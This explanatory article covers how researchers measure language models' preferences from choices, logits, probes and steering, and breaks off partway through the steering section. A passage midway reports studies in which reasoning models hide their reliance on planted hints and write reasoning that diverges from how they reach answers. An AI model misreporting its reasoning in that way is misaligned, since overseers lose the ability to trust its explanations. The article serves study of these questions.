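# What a generative AI model's internals reveal about the preferences it encodes

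## What makes a generative model a black box, and what would count as finding a preference in it?

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a very large collection of existing examples. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. People also use them to make or support decisions, such as which portfolio to hold, whether a patient's record points to a disease, or which of two answers is better. Many of these questions have no single correct answer, but a model's choices still follow a pattern, which researchers call a preference. Any preferences a model has form during training, without a programmer specifying them. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output.

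Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers and the calculations that use them. Whether researchers can find a preference this way depends partly on what happens inside a model when it chooses, and partly on what they count as a preference.

### How a model produces a token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

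Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the step in detail. The model first looks up each input token in a table to get a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Each head calculates how much each earlier position matters to the current one and adds a vector mixed in those proportions. The feed-forward block then handles each position separately, adding a vector for each pattern it detects in that position's vector. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example,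 has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. (Why the final position? Because a position can draw only on itself and on earlier ones, so the last is the only one with access to the whole text.) A function known as softmax then turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities:

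$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. When it is near zero, the token with the highest logit is chosen almost every time, and as it rises the probabilities become more equal. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling.

### One forced choice, followed through

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models questions like this one. Option A is a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (how widely the returns scatter) of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt asks for only A or B, and the text ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the answer.

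At the position of the "5", the residual stream initially contains little more than the digit. Attention can add the information that this digit is a return and belongs to Option A. At the last word, "Option", the stream must contain whatever will separate A from B, because the model computes the logits for its answer only from there. Nobody knows in advance how a given model gets from the digit to that information.

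The outcome depends on the difference between two logits:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}$$

The formulas that Buchanan and Foster fitted to each model's choices imply that, for this pair of portfolios, Gemma 4 (31B), an open model from Google, favours B by about 8 logits. At temperature 1, it would answer B more than 99.9% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) favours B by only about 0.13 logits, so it would answer B about 53% of the time. Both models "prefer B", but asking each of them once would not show how much stronger Gemma's preference is.

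The raw gap also reflects factors unrelated to the portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, Gemma 4 still put nearly all its probability on one of the two labels. The experimenters cancelled this bias by asking each question twice with the labels swapped, so the formulas above leave it out. Softmax also covers the whole vocabulary, so a model can put probability on tokens other than A and B. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens.

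One property of this machinery makes inspection look feasible. Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the logit gap is a sum of contributions, as Ferrando and colleagues show for logits in general:

$$u_A-u_B=\sum_c r_c\cdot(w_A-w_B)$$

Here $r_c$ is the vector that component $c$ (an attention head, a feed-forward block, or the original token lookup) added at the final position, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the parts of the last matrix that score A and B. The formula omits a rescaling step just before that matrix. Anyone who has the model can therefore list which components pushed towards A and which towards B. But the list doesn't fully explain the choice, because a component in layer 30 that pushes strongly towards B may only be passing on what components in layer 12 computed.

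### Weights and activations

That choice depended on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. The weights are the values in the matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the values the model computes from the weights on each input, including every state of the residual stream, so they change with the prompt. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as the information and weights as what reads, transforms and writes it.

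Interpretability has advanced mostly through methods that study activations rather than weights, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) observes. Researchers run the model on inputs they choose and examine the activations that result. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that if only a certain trigger phrase sets off a behaviour, researchers won't see it in the activations unless they feed in that phrase. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that accounts built from activations make it hard to predict how the model will work on a different range of inputs. So if researchers use only portfolio questions to study how a model handles risk, their findings may well carry over to loans or surgery, but that has to be tested separately.

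Some methods analyze the weights themselves, mostly in small models. Bushnaq and colleagues split a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into pieces. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to diagnose other networks from their raw weights, using networks with about 2,000 weights each. Cao and colleagues worked at the largest scale, demonstrating a decomposition on Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Even these methods do not avoid inputs entirely. Bushnaq and colleagues look for pieces of which only a few matter on any given input, and finding them requires supplying inputs.

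### Three reasons for calling a model a black box

The simplest reason a generative model is a black box is that its owner withholds the weights. Users of the leading commercial models have black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lets an auditor run stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it. Inspection techniques can't get around an owner's secrecy, so the owner has to grant access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster could read the exact logits of open models from a single run, but for most closed models they had to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers.

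A model can also be a black box even when its weights are public. Anyone can download Gemma 4, but the file contains some 31 billion numbers, with no labels to show which of them relate to risk or to anything else. Inspection aims to find out what particular numbers do.

A model's size also makes it a black box. Even if every number had a label, the calculation behind a single token would have far more steps than a person could follow. In a 2016 passage quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described this as a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Inspection can help only by replacing the full calculation with a shorter account, which is at best a partial solution because it omits steps. How well it works depends on whether those steps mattered.

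Other authors classify opacity differently. Burrell includes the user's lack of technical training, which education can address, though unlabelled weights are opaque to experts too. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that Cynthia Rudin separates models too complex for anyone to understand from models that are merely proprietary. Her example of the second kind is a program that courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending, which is secret but, according to its documentation, not especially complicated. Today's leading commercial language models are both proprietary and too complex for anyone to understand.

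### What "the model prefers X" can mean

Training happens in stages, and preferences could enter at any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of mostly human writing. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, often using human or AI judgements of its answers. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compares the model to an author and the assistant to a character it writes. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should act in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

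Such a character is a persona, and a prompt can replace it with another. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to adopt an "evil" persona. Its preferences among tasks had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the default assistant, even though the weights were identical. A claim about what "the model" prefers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which persona was active.

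It is also ambiguous between four claims:

- The model tends to choose X. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the word this way, for a stable disposition to choose. Economists speak of a revealed preference.
- The model says it favours X. This is a stated preference, and in people it often differs from the revealed one, because stated preferences lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) expects the same of models that learned from human text.
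- The activations contain a signal that favours X, and the signal drives the choice. Gilg and colleagues call it an evaluative representation: it registers ice cream as good, where a descriptive one registers it as cold. Mere correlation is not enough. Altering the signal has to alter the choice, which is what researchers test by steering, that is, by adding a vector to the activations.
- Training rewarded X. This is a fact about the model's history, and the best evidence for it lies in training records, which outsiders seldom get to see.

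What a model chooses, what its training rewarded and what it says it prefers can differ, even for a dull chore. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between a job and a version twice as long, then do the one they picked. Some jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious. So they tend to choose less sorting, although post-training presumably rewarded them for sorting whatever a user asked them to sort. Wang and colleagues infer this reward from how developers generally train assistants; they had no pretrained versions to compare. If asked whether it minds alphabetising 160 words, one of these models might well reply that it is glad to help, though the experiment did not include that question.

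It is also unclear what happens inside the model. Perhaps its activations mark sorting as unfavourable, and this determines the choice. Or perhaps the model has learned from human writing to pick the smaller number when the work sounds boring, without evaluating the work at all. Both would produce the same choices. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the next choice between 80 words and 160, but it does matter for guessing what the model will do with a tedious job that comes in only one size.

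The four do not have to diverge. Buchanan and Foster made reward and choice agree by retraining Llama 3.1 (8B) towards risk attitudes they had picked beforehand, after which its choices closely matched the targets.

### Why the model's own account may not be enough

A simpler alternative is to ask the model why it chose B, but its answer is weaker evidence of its preferences than its record of choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with choices between two options that each had four graded attributes (for a drug, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). They fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's past choices. It predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the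 time. Some of these mismatches are near-ties, where two attributes mattered about equally. The rest look real, because in 314 cases of disagreement, deleting the inferred attribute from the question changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while deleting the named one changed it 36.0% of the time.

Models did worse when the question called for numbers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm and against deferring the decision. The weights GPT-5 gave at its minimal reasoning setting implied the decision it made in 24.2% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three available actions. For the other three models, the figure was between 41% and 58%. Weights inferred from the models' choices matched their decisions much more often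 (82.2% for GPT-5 at the same setting), partly because they were fitted to those choices.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not necessarily give a better view of how they reach the answer. When the model produces its answer, its attention heads can draw on the original prompt as directly as on the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the result as a shortcut from prompt to answer, in which the reasoning may read well, and even correlate with the answer, without being the computation that produced it.

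Experimenters look for the shortcut by planting a misleading hint in the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews research in which reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of those cases, the model's reasoning text and its visible answer diverged. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so how much a reader can learn from the visible answer depends heavily on the model.

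## How are a model's preferences measured from its choices?

A model's past choices predict its next one better than its own explanations do, so researchers mostly measure its preferences by making it choose. In the usual method, pairwise elicitation, they write a list of options, show the model two at a time and ask for A or B. They ask each question several times, because sampling makes the answers vary, and in both orders, because many models favor one label regardless of which option it stands for. Then they look for a set of numbers, one per option, that predicts all the choices. Each number is called that option's fitted utility.

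### From choices to utilities

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a coffee mug in 15 of 20 answers, and the mug over $10 in 14 of 20 (these counts are made up). The simplest way to turn such counts into utilities is to assume that the odds depend only on the difference between the two options' utilities:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this logistic form the Bradley–Terry model. Odds of 15 to 5 place the kayak 1.10 above the mug (the natural logarithm of 3), and odds of 14 to 6 place the mug 0.85 above the $10. The kayak should therefore be 1.95 above the $10, so the model should choose it at odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5% of the time. Nobody has yet asked the model to choose between the kayak and the $10, so asking it tests this prediction. If the model picks the kayak 17 or 18 times out of 20, a single scale describes all three comparisons. If it usually picks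 the money, its preferences are circular (kayak over mug, mug over $10, $10 over kayak), and no three numbers will fit them.

With hundreds of options the gaps never add up perfectly, and the utilities have to be a compromise. Maximum likelihood chooses the ones that make the recorded answers most probable. That is, it maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\log P(i \succ j)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the model chose $i$ over $j$. Only differences between utilities affect this sum, so adding 5 to every utility changes nothing. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean that the model dislikes an option, only that the option ranks below whatever the researchers put at zero.

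An older form, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, treats each option's utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. At every comparison each option draws a value from its curve, and the higher value wins:

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every option has the same spread, this form predicts that the kayak beats the $10 about 88% of the time, so the choice of form usually matters little. The advantage of Thurstone's form is that it allows some options to have a wider spread than others.

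An Elo score, familiar from chess, is a Bradley–Terry utility in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of utility is about 174 points, and the model will choose an option with a 100-point lead over another about 64% of the time. Chess federations adjust ratings after each game, but researchers who already have all the model's answers can fit every rating at once.

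### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some concerned the model ("You receive a kayak") and others the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). Each prompt presented two of them as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The researchers tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

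Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, 10 times in each order. They started with random pairs, fitted Thurstone utilities, and then kept adding pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose events had appeared in few comparisons. They tested the fit on randomly chosen held-out pairs.

GPT-4o's utilities predicted its preferred option in 92.0% of those held-out pairs. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a simulated chooser that answered at random, and its utilities predicted 50.3%. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its favoured option 90.3% of its answers on average. (The random chooser managed 58.7%, because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten and ten.)

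Larger models had more coherent preferences. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences were rarer in larger models, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and their utilities were more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this similarity comes from overlapping pretraining data.

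The basic finding has held up. Wang and colleagues again found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences, this time using real tasks and a wider range of models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies), and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model by current standards, the figure was 93.6%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable with those in *Utility Engineering* because the options differ, but a model clearly no longer needs to be very large to have a coherent ranking.

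A good fit shows that a model's choices are coherent enough for one ranking to account for them. This is a narrower claim than Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". A model would fit just as well if it ranked events by how welcome most human writers would find them, or if it had learned to play a character with consistent tastes. A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the model will work harder for what it ranks highly, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between preference and effort.

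Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on three Llama models to predict each event's utility, both mean and variance, from the activations the model produced when processing the event's description. The probe's accuracy was near chance for the model with one billion weights and approached the accuracy of the fitted utilities for the one with 70 billion. So the larger model's activations contain information about its ranking, though probing alone can't show that the model uses this information to choose.

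### Disputes over the questions

The paper's most controversial numbers are exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$, such as lives in a particular country:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

"Utility Engineering" calculates how many units of one good a model values as much as a given amount of another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life.

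That trade is inferred from the curves, and it is sensitive to their slope. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the rate between them is $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$. A gap of 1.15 between the intercepts gives a rate of about 3 when the slope is 1, but about 10 when the slope is 0.5. So if a model barely distinguishes ten lives saved from a hundred, the slope is small, and a mild preference between countries produces a large ratio.

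The wording of the prompt also matters, because the model has to choose which of two observations it would prefer to be true, not whom to save. Suppose one observation is that someone was cured of a disease that is almost unknown in their country. The cure is good news, but the presence of the disease there is bad news. A person could therefore rank this observation below a cure in a country where the disease is common and still value both patients equally.

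The wording of the options seems to affect the results a good deal. When one critic reran the experiment with a prompt that also stated who would die under each option, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions depend on an unstated baseline, which each model may fill in differently, but they report little distortion in practice.

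They also tested the effect of rewording directly by translating the questions into seven languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, changing the labels, and placing them inside long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities before and after these changes correlated strongly. That is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about exchange rates, because the correlation stays high if the gaps between a few countries shrink while very different outcomes, such as cures and kayaks, keep their order.

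Another dispute concerns indifference, which a forced choice between A and B can't record. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two more answers, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked for their stated preferences, the models chose these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) retested the countries from the exchange-rate study using graded scales. A four-point scale without a midpoint produced a hierarchy of countries much like the one in *Utility Engineering*, but a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint gave very different results.

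Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference between two options by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o answered A when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000, it chose the same option in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and across many models it made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out pairs.

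This works when a model finds two options equally good. It works less well when the model would answer "depends", because a utility scale has to place every option above, below or level with every other. Neutral answers aren't a clean measure of indifference either. Developers often train assistants not to take sides on sensitive subjects, and a model trained that way may decline to rank two countries regardless of which it would choose if forced.

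### Reading the utility from the logits

All these methods estimate utilities from answers. With 20 answers per question, they can't separate a strong preference from a very strong one, because in both cases the model picks the same option all 20 times. Buchanan and Foster point out that researchers don't need to estimate utilities for an open-weight model, because the last step of the model's calculation already has the form of a utility model.

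Economists have long used random utility models to explain why people choose inconsistently. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person takes whichever total is highest. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is exactly equivalent to this:

$$U_i=u_i+\tau\varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and the shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution function $e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}$. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so a choice between two options obeys the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logits divided by the temperature in place of the utilities. If A has a logit of 2, B has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model picks A with probability 0.73 at temperature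 1. At temperature 0.5, the effective gap doubles and the probability rises to 0.88. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, but its preference is no stronger because the logits haven't changed.

An economist studying people sees only their choices, and has to assume a distribution for the random shocks before estimating the utilities. In a language model, the sampling software generates the shocks, so researchers know their distribution and can read the utilities from a single run.

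The equivalence holds for any model that uses softmax, though, even one with random weights. Such a model's logits also give a consistent ranking within a single prompt, since any list of numbers does. The rankings could still be inconsistent from one prompt to the next, and Buchanan and Foster tested for that before treating the logits as preferences.

### Six tests of consistency

One study tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models, none of which reasoned before answering. The models chose among portfolios from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each test measures a property that economists require of a rational chooser, and a perfect score is 1.

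| Property | What the model should do | Scores across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios equally | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
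| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well on the properties that concern the portfolios themselves. They always favoured the plainly better option, and their preferences rarely formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, and every other model scored above 0.95.

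The failures came from features that should make no difference. Given two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they put nearly all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster say in their main text that this has no economic consequence, since either label yields the same portfolio. But in their appendix, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often an open-weight model chose the same position both times, and so answered by position rather than content. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs that were equal under the model's own fitted utility.

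Those figures support Mazeika and colleagues' claim about indifference, because position influences the choice more as the options become more closely matched. But the 14% comes from real trade-offs, which are exactly the questions on which people would want to know a model's preference. An investor who asks a model only once to choose between two portfolios could get a different answer by listing them in the other order.

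Every model's odds of choosing portfolio A over portfolio B changed when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, C, that was worse than both. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored best at 0.920, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%. Gemma 4 scored worst at 0.122, which corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15.

This comparison understates Gemma 4's stability, however, because the score depends on how many logits the gap moved, and Gemma 4's logits are far more responsive in general. An improvement of one percentage point in return shifts its gap by about 1.5 logits, compared with 0.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Converted to return, the average scores imply that the useless third option moved Gemma 4's gap by the equivalent of roughly 1.8 percentage points and Llama's by roughly 4.2. By that measure, Llama was less stable, and it scored well because its preferences were weak.

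Buchanan and Foster also suggest that models sensitive to position tend to be sensitive to a third option, but the link looks weak in their table. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on identical portfolios and 0.802 with a third option added, while Gemma 2 (9B) scored 0.797 on the first test and 0.327 on the second.

### Measuring a risk attitude, and installing one

To turn the logits into a risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the model values portfolio $i$ by a simple formula:

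$$V_i=\mu_i-\beta(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2), \qquad u_i=\kappa V_i+\text{constant}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive $\beta$ means the model is risk-averse, and $\kappa$ is the responsiveness discussed above. To estimate $\beta$, they regressed each pair's logit gap, corrected for position, on the differences in $\mu$ and in $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, then took the ratio of the two coefficients. For the proprietary models, they estimated $\beta$ by maximum likelihood from repeated answers.

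All twelve models were risk averse, with $\beta$ running from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B). For example, if a model chooses between a safe portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%, the formula favours the risky one when $\beta$ is below about 0.0066. At temperature 1, Qwen would pick the risky portfolio about 73% of the time and Ministral about 40% of the time.

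The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. It fitted some proprietary models less closely, especially Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

But these estimates depend on how the question is worded. Buchanan and Foster repeated the exercise on the open-weight models with two other wordings, one of them a compact layout with almost no sentences. Gemma 4's estimate hardly changed. Ministral's $\beta$ dropped from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both new wordings, enough to make it favour the risky portfolio in the example above. Llama 3.1 (8B) went from 0.0091 to 0.00015 in the compact layout, which is close to ignoring risk. All the models remained risk averse, but their ranking by caution changed with the wording.

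Letting a model reason before it answers also changes the result. When Buchanan and Foster tested four models this way, $\beta$ fell in two and rose in two. The bias towards a position grew in three of the models, including Llama 3.1 (8B), where it rose from 0.17 logits to 2.63. In Qwen 3 (8B), the bias switched to the other option. This affects how much we can learn from single-token measurements about current models, many of which reason at length by default.

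In the most convincing check on the method, Buchanan and Foster knew the right answer beforehand because they had retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two risk attitudes, one nearly indifferent to risk ($\beta=0.0001$) and one more averse to it ($\beta=0.0045$). For each training pair, they calculated the logit gap that the target formula implies and adjusted the weights to bring the model's gap closer to it. They also penalised the model for favouring a label, putting probability on other tokens, or changing the odds when a third option appeared.

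On new portfolio pairs, they measured $\beta$ as 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence interval, but by their own standard errors neither does, though the misses are too small to matter for almost any choice. Training took under an hour for the more risk-averse model and about two and a half hours for the other. So anyone with the weights and some computing power can give a small model the risk attitude they choose, at least for questions of this form.

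An earlier version of the training, which lacked most of the extra penalties, also hit both risk targets. But the resulting models scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on the test with a third option, compared with 0.948 and 0.800 under the full training. A model can therefore have the risk attitude its trainers wanted and still change its odds between A and B when an irrelevant option C is added.

### What a logit gap leaves out

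Logits measure how strongly a model leans towards an answer when it responds to a particular prompt. They are better for this than counting answers because they are exact and take little computation to obtain. But they come at the end of the model's calculation, and many different calculations could produce the same difference between two answers' logits. A lead of one logit for the risky portfolio might come from weighing return against risk, from a tendency to pick the larger first number, or from an association between "12%" and success stories in the pretraining data. Swapping the labels removes only the effect of the label, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

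Varying the portfolios rules out some explanations of how a model chooses. For instance, a model that used only returns would have a $\beta$ of zero, and none of the twelve did under the main wording. But the logits don't show how the model computes them, even for the retrained Llama, whose training target was a known formula. It may compute something like return minus a penalty for risk, or it may interpolate between the thousands of portfolio pairs in its training data. Interpolation would produce nearly the same logits on portfolios similar to those pairs, but could be badly wrong on a portfolio with a standard deviation of 200%.

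## Does a model carry an internal signal of how much it favours an option?

To find out whether a model works out how good each option is before it chooses, researchers look for a signal in its activations while it is still reading the options. If the signal exists, a linear probe should be able to read the model's preferences from it, and changing the signal by steering should change the model's choices.

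### Reading a preference with a linear probe

A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to extract a quantity from activations. It multiplies each number in the residual stream at one token by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

$$\hat{u}=w\cdot x+b$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $w$ holds the probe's weights (separate from the model's, which don't change), $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{u}$ is an estimate of the option's fitted utility. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers take options whose utilities $u_i$ they have already fitted from the model's choices, record the activations $x_i$ that each option produces, and minimise

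$$\sum_i (u_i-w\cdot x_i-b)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum measures how far the estimates are from the fitted utilities. The other term, which makes this ridge regression, penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. The penalty matters because the probe has a weight for every number in the residual stream, which in Gemma-3-27B, for example, contains 5,376 numbers at each token. With fewer options than that, a probe without the penalty could match every utility perfectly, even if the utilities were random. A good fit to the training options therefore isn't enough to show that the residual stream encodes the utilities, so researchers test the probe on options they held back from training.

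In a study published in May 2026 and revised in October, Gilg and colleagues trained probes on two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They gathered 6,000 tasks: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition maths problems, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, then fitted utilities to those choices, as in *Utility Engineering*. They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activations around the end of the user's message. Since each set of activations comes from a single task, the probe can't be detecting which of two tasks the model is about to pick.

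They trained the probes on 5,000 tasks and tested them on the other 1,000. The estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, accounting for about 75% and 89% of the variation. Other researchers have also decoded preferences this way. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), a probe that sorts activations into two classes was right on 82% of held-out preference trials.

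### Favouring a task or recognising it

Being able to predict a model's choices from its activations can't by itself show that the model evaluates its options. Suppose a model nearly always picks a maths problem over a request to write a scam email. Its activations must record that one text is about maths and the other about a scam, because the model needs that information to respond. A probe that detected only this difference in topic would predict the model's choices very well, even if nothing inside the model registered either task as good or bad.

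To check whether the probes work on unfamiliar topics, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every topic. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, so the probes weren't relying on topic alone. They could still have relied on descriptive features found across topics, such as how harmful or difficult a task is.

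The researchers therefore trained a comparison probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. There is no particular reason for that vector to reflect Gemma's preferences. The comparison probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on the models' activations, and the gap widened on new topics. This result helps but isn't decisive, since Gemma's activations may simply contain more detail about the tasks than the encoder's output does.

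A better test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and supplied each with a reply that did what the user asked. On the probe, read at the end of Gemma's reply, the harmful exchanges scored an average of 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to be a cruel character called Damien Kross, the harmful exchanges scored 1.15 higher than the harmless ones. The difference on the encoder's probe shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

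This is the study's most striking result, but it is narrow. The sign flipped cleanly only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. Personas can also affect the encoder's probe. When a prompt told the model to lie, that probe reversed its scores for true and false statements, as Gemma's did.

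Smaller edits give more convincing evidence. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed one sentence, for instance from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to one calling them painfully dull. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score rose from the negative version to the positive one. The task that matched the edited sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so a probe that detected only a shared topic would not have produced this result. They also tested conflicting preferences, for instance with a prompt saying that the model loved cheese but found maths tedious, paired with a maths problem about cheese. Across such cases, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

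It is unclear exactly what the probe tracks. It also separates true statements from false ones, although it was not trained to do so. The average scores for the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and about 1.3 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues see this as a strength, because an evaluative representation should have the same meaning in contexts that have little else in common. But a signal for "this is what the current character would say or do" would also favour truths for an honest assistant, falsehoods for a liar and cruelty for Damien Kross. Such a signal would be hard to tell apart from an evaluative representation by reading activations, and the two may not be fully distinct.

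### Changing a choice by steering

In steering, the vector that researchers add is a multiple of a chosen direction, such as the probe's weights:

$$x' = x + c\,N\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $N$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, so $c=0.06$ means a push 6% as long as a typical vector. The push raises the probe's score by construction, so the test is whether it also changes the model's choices.

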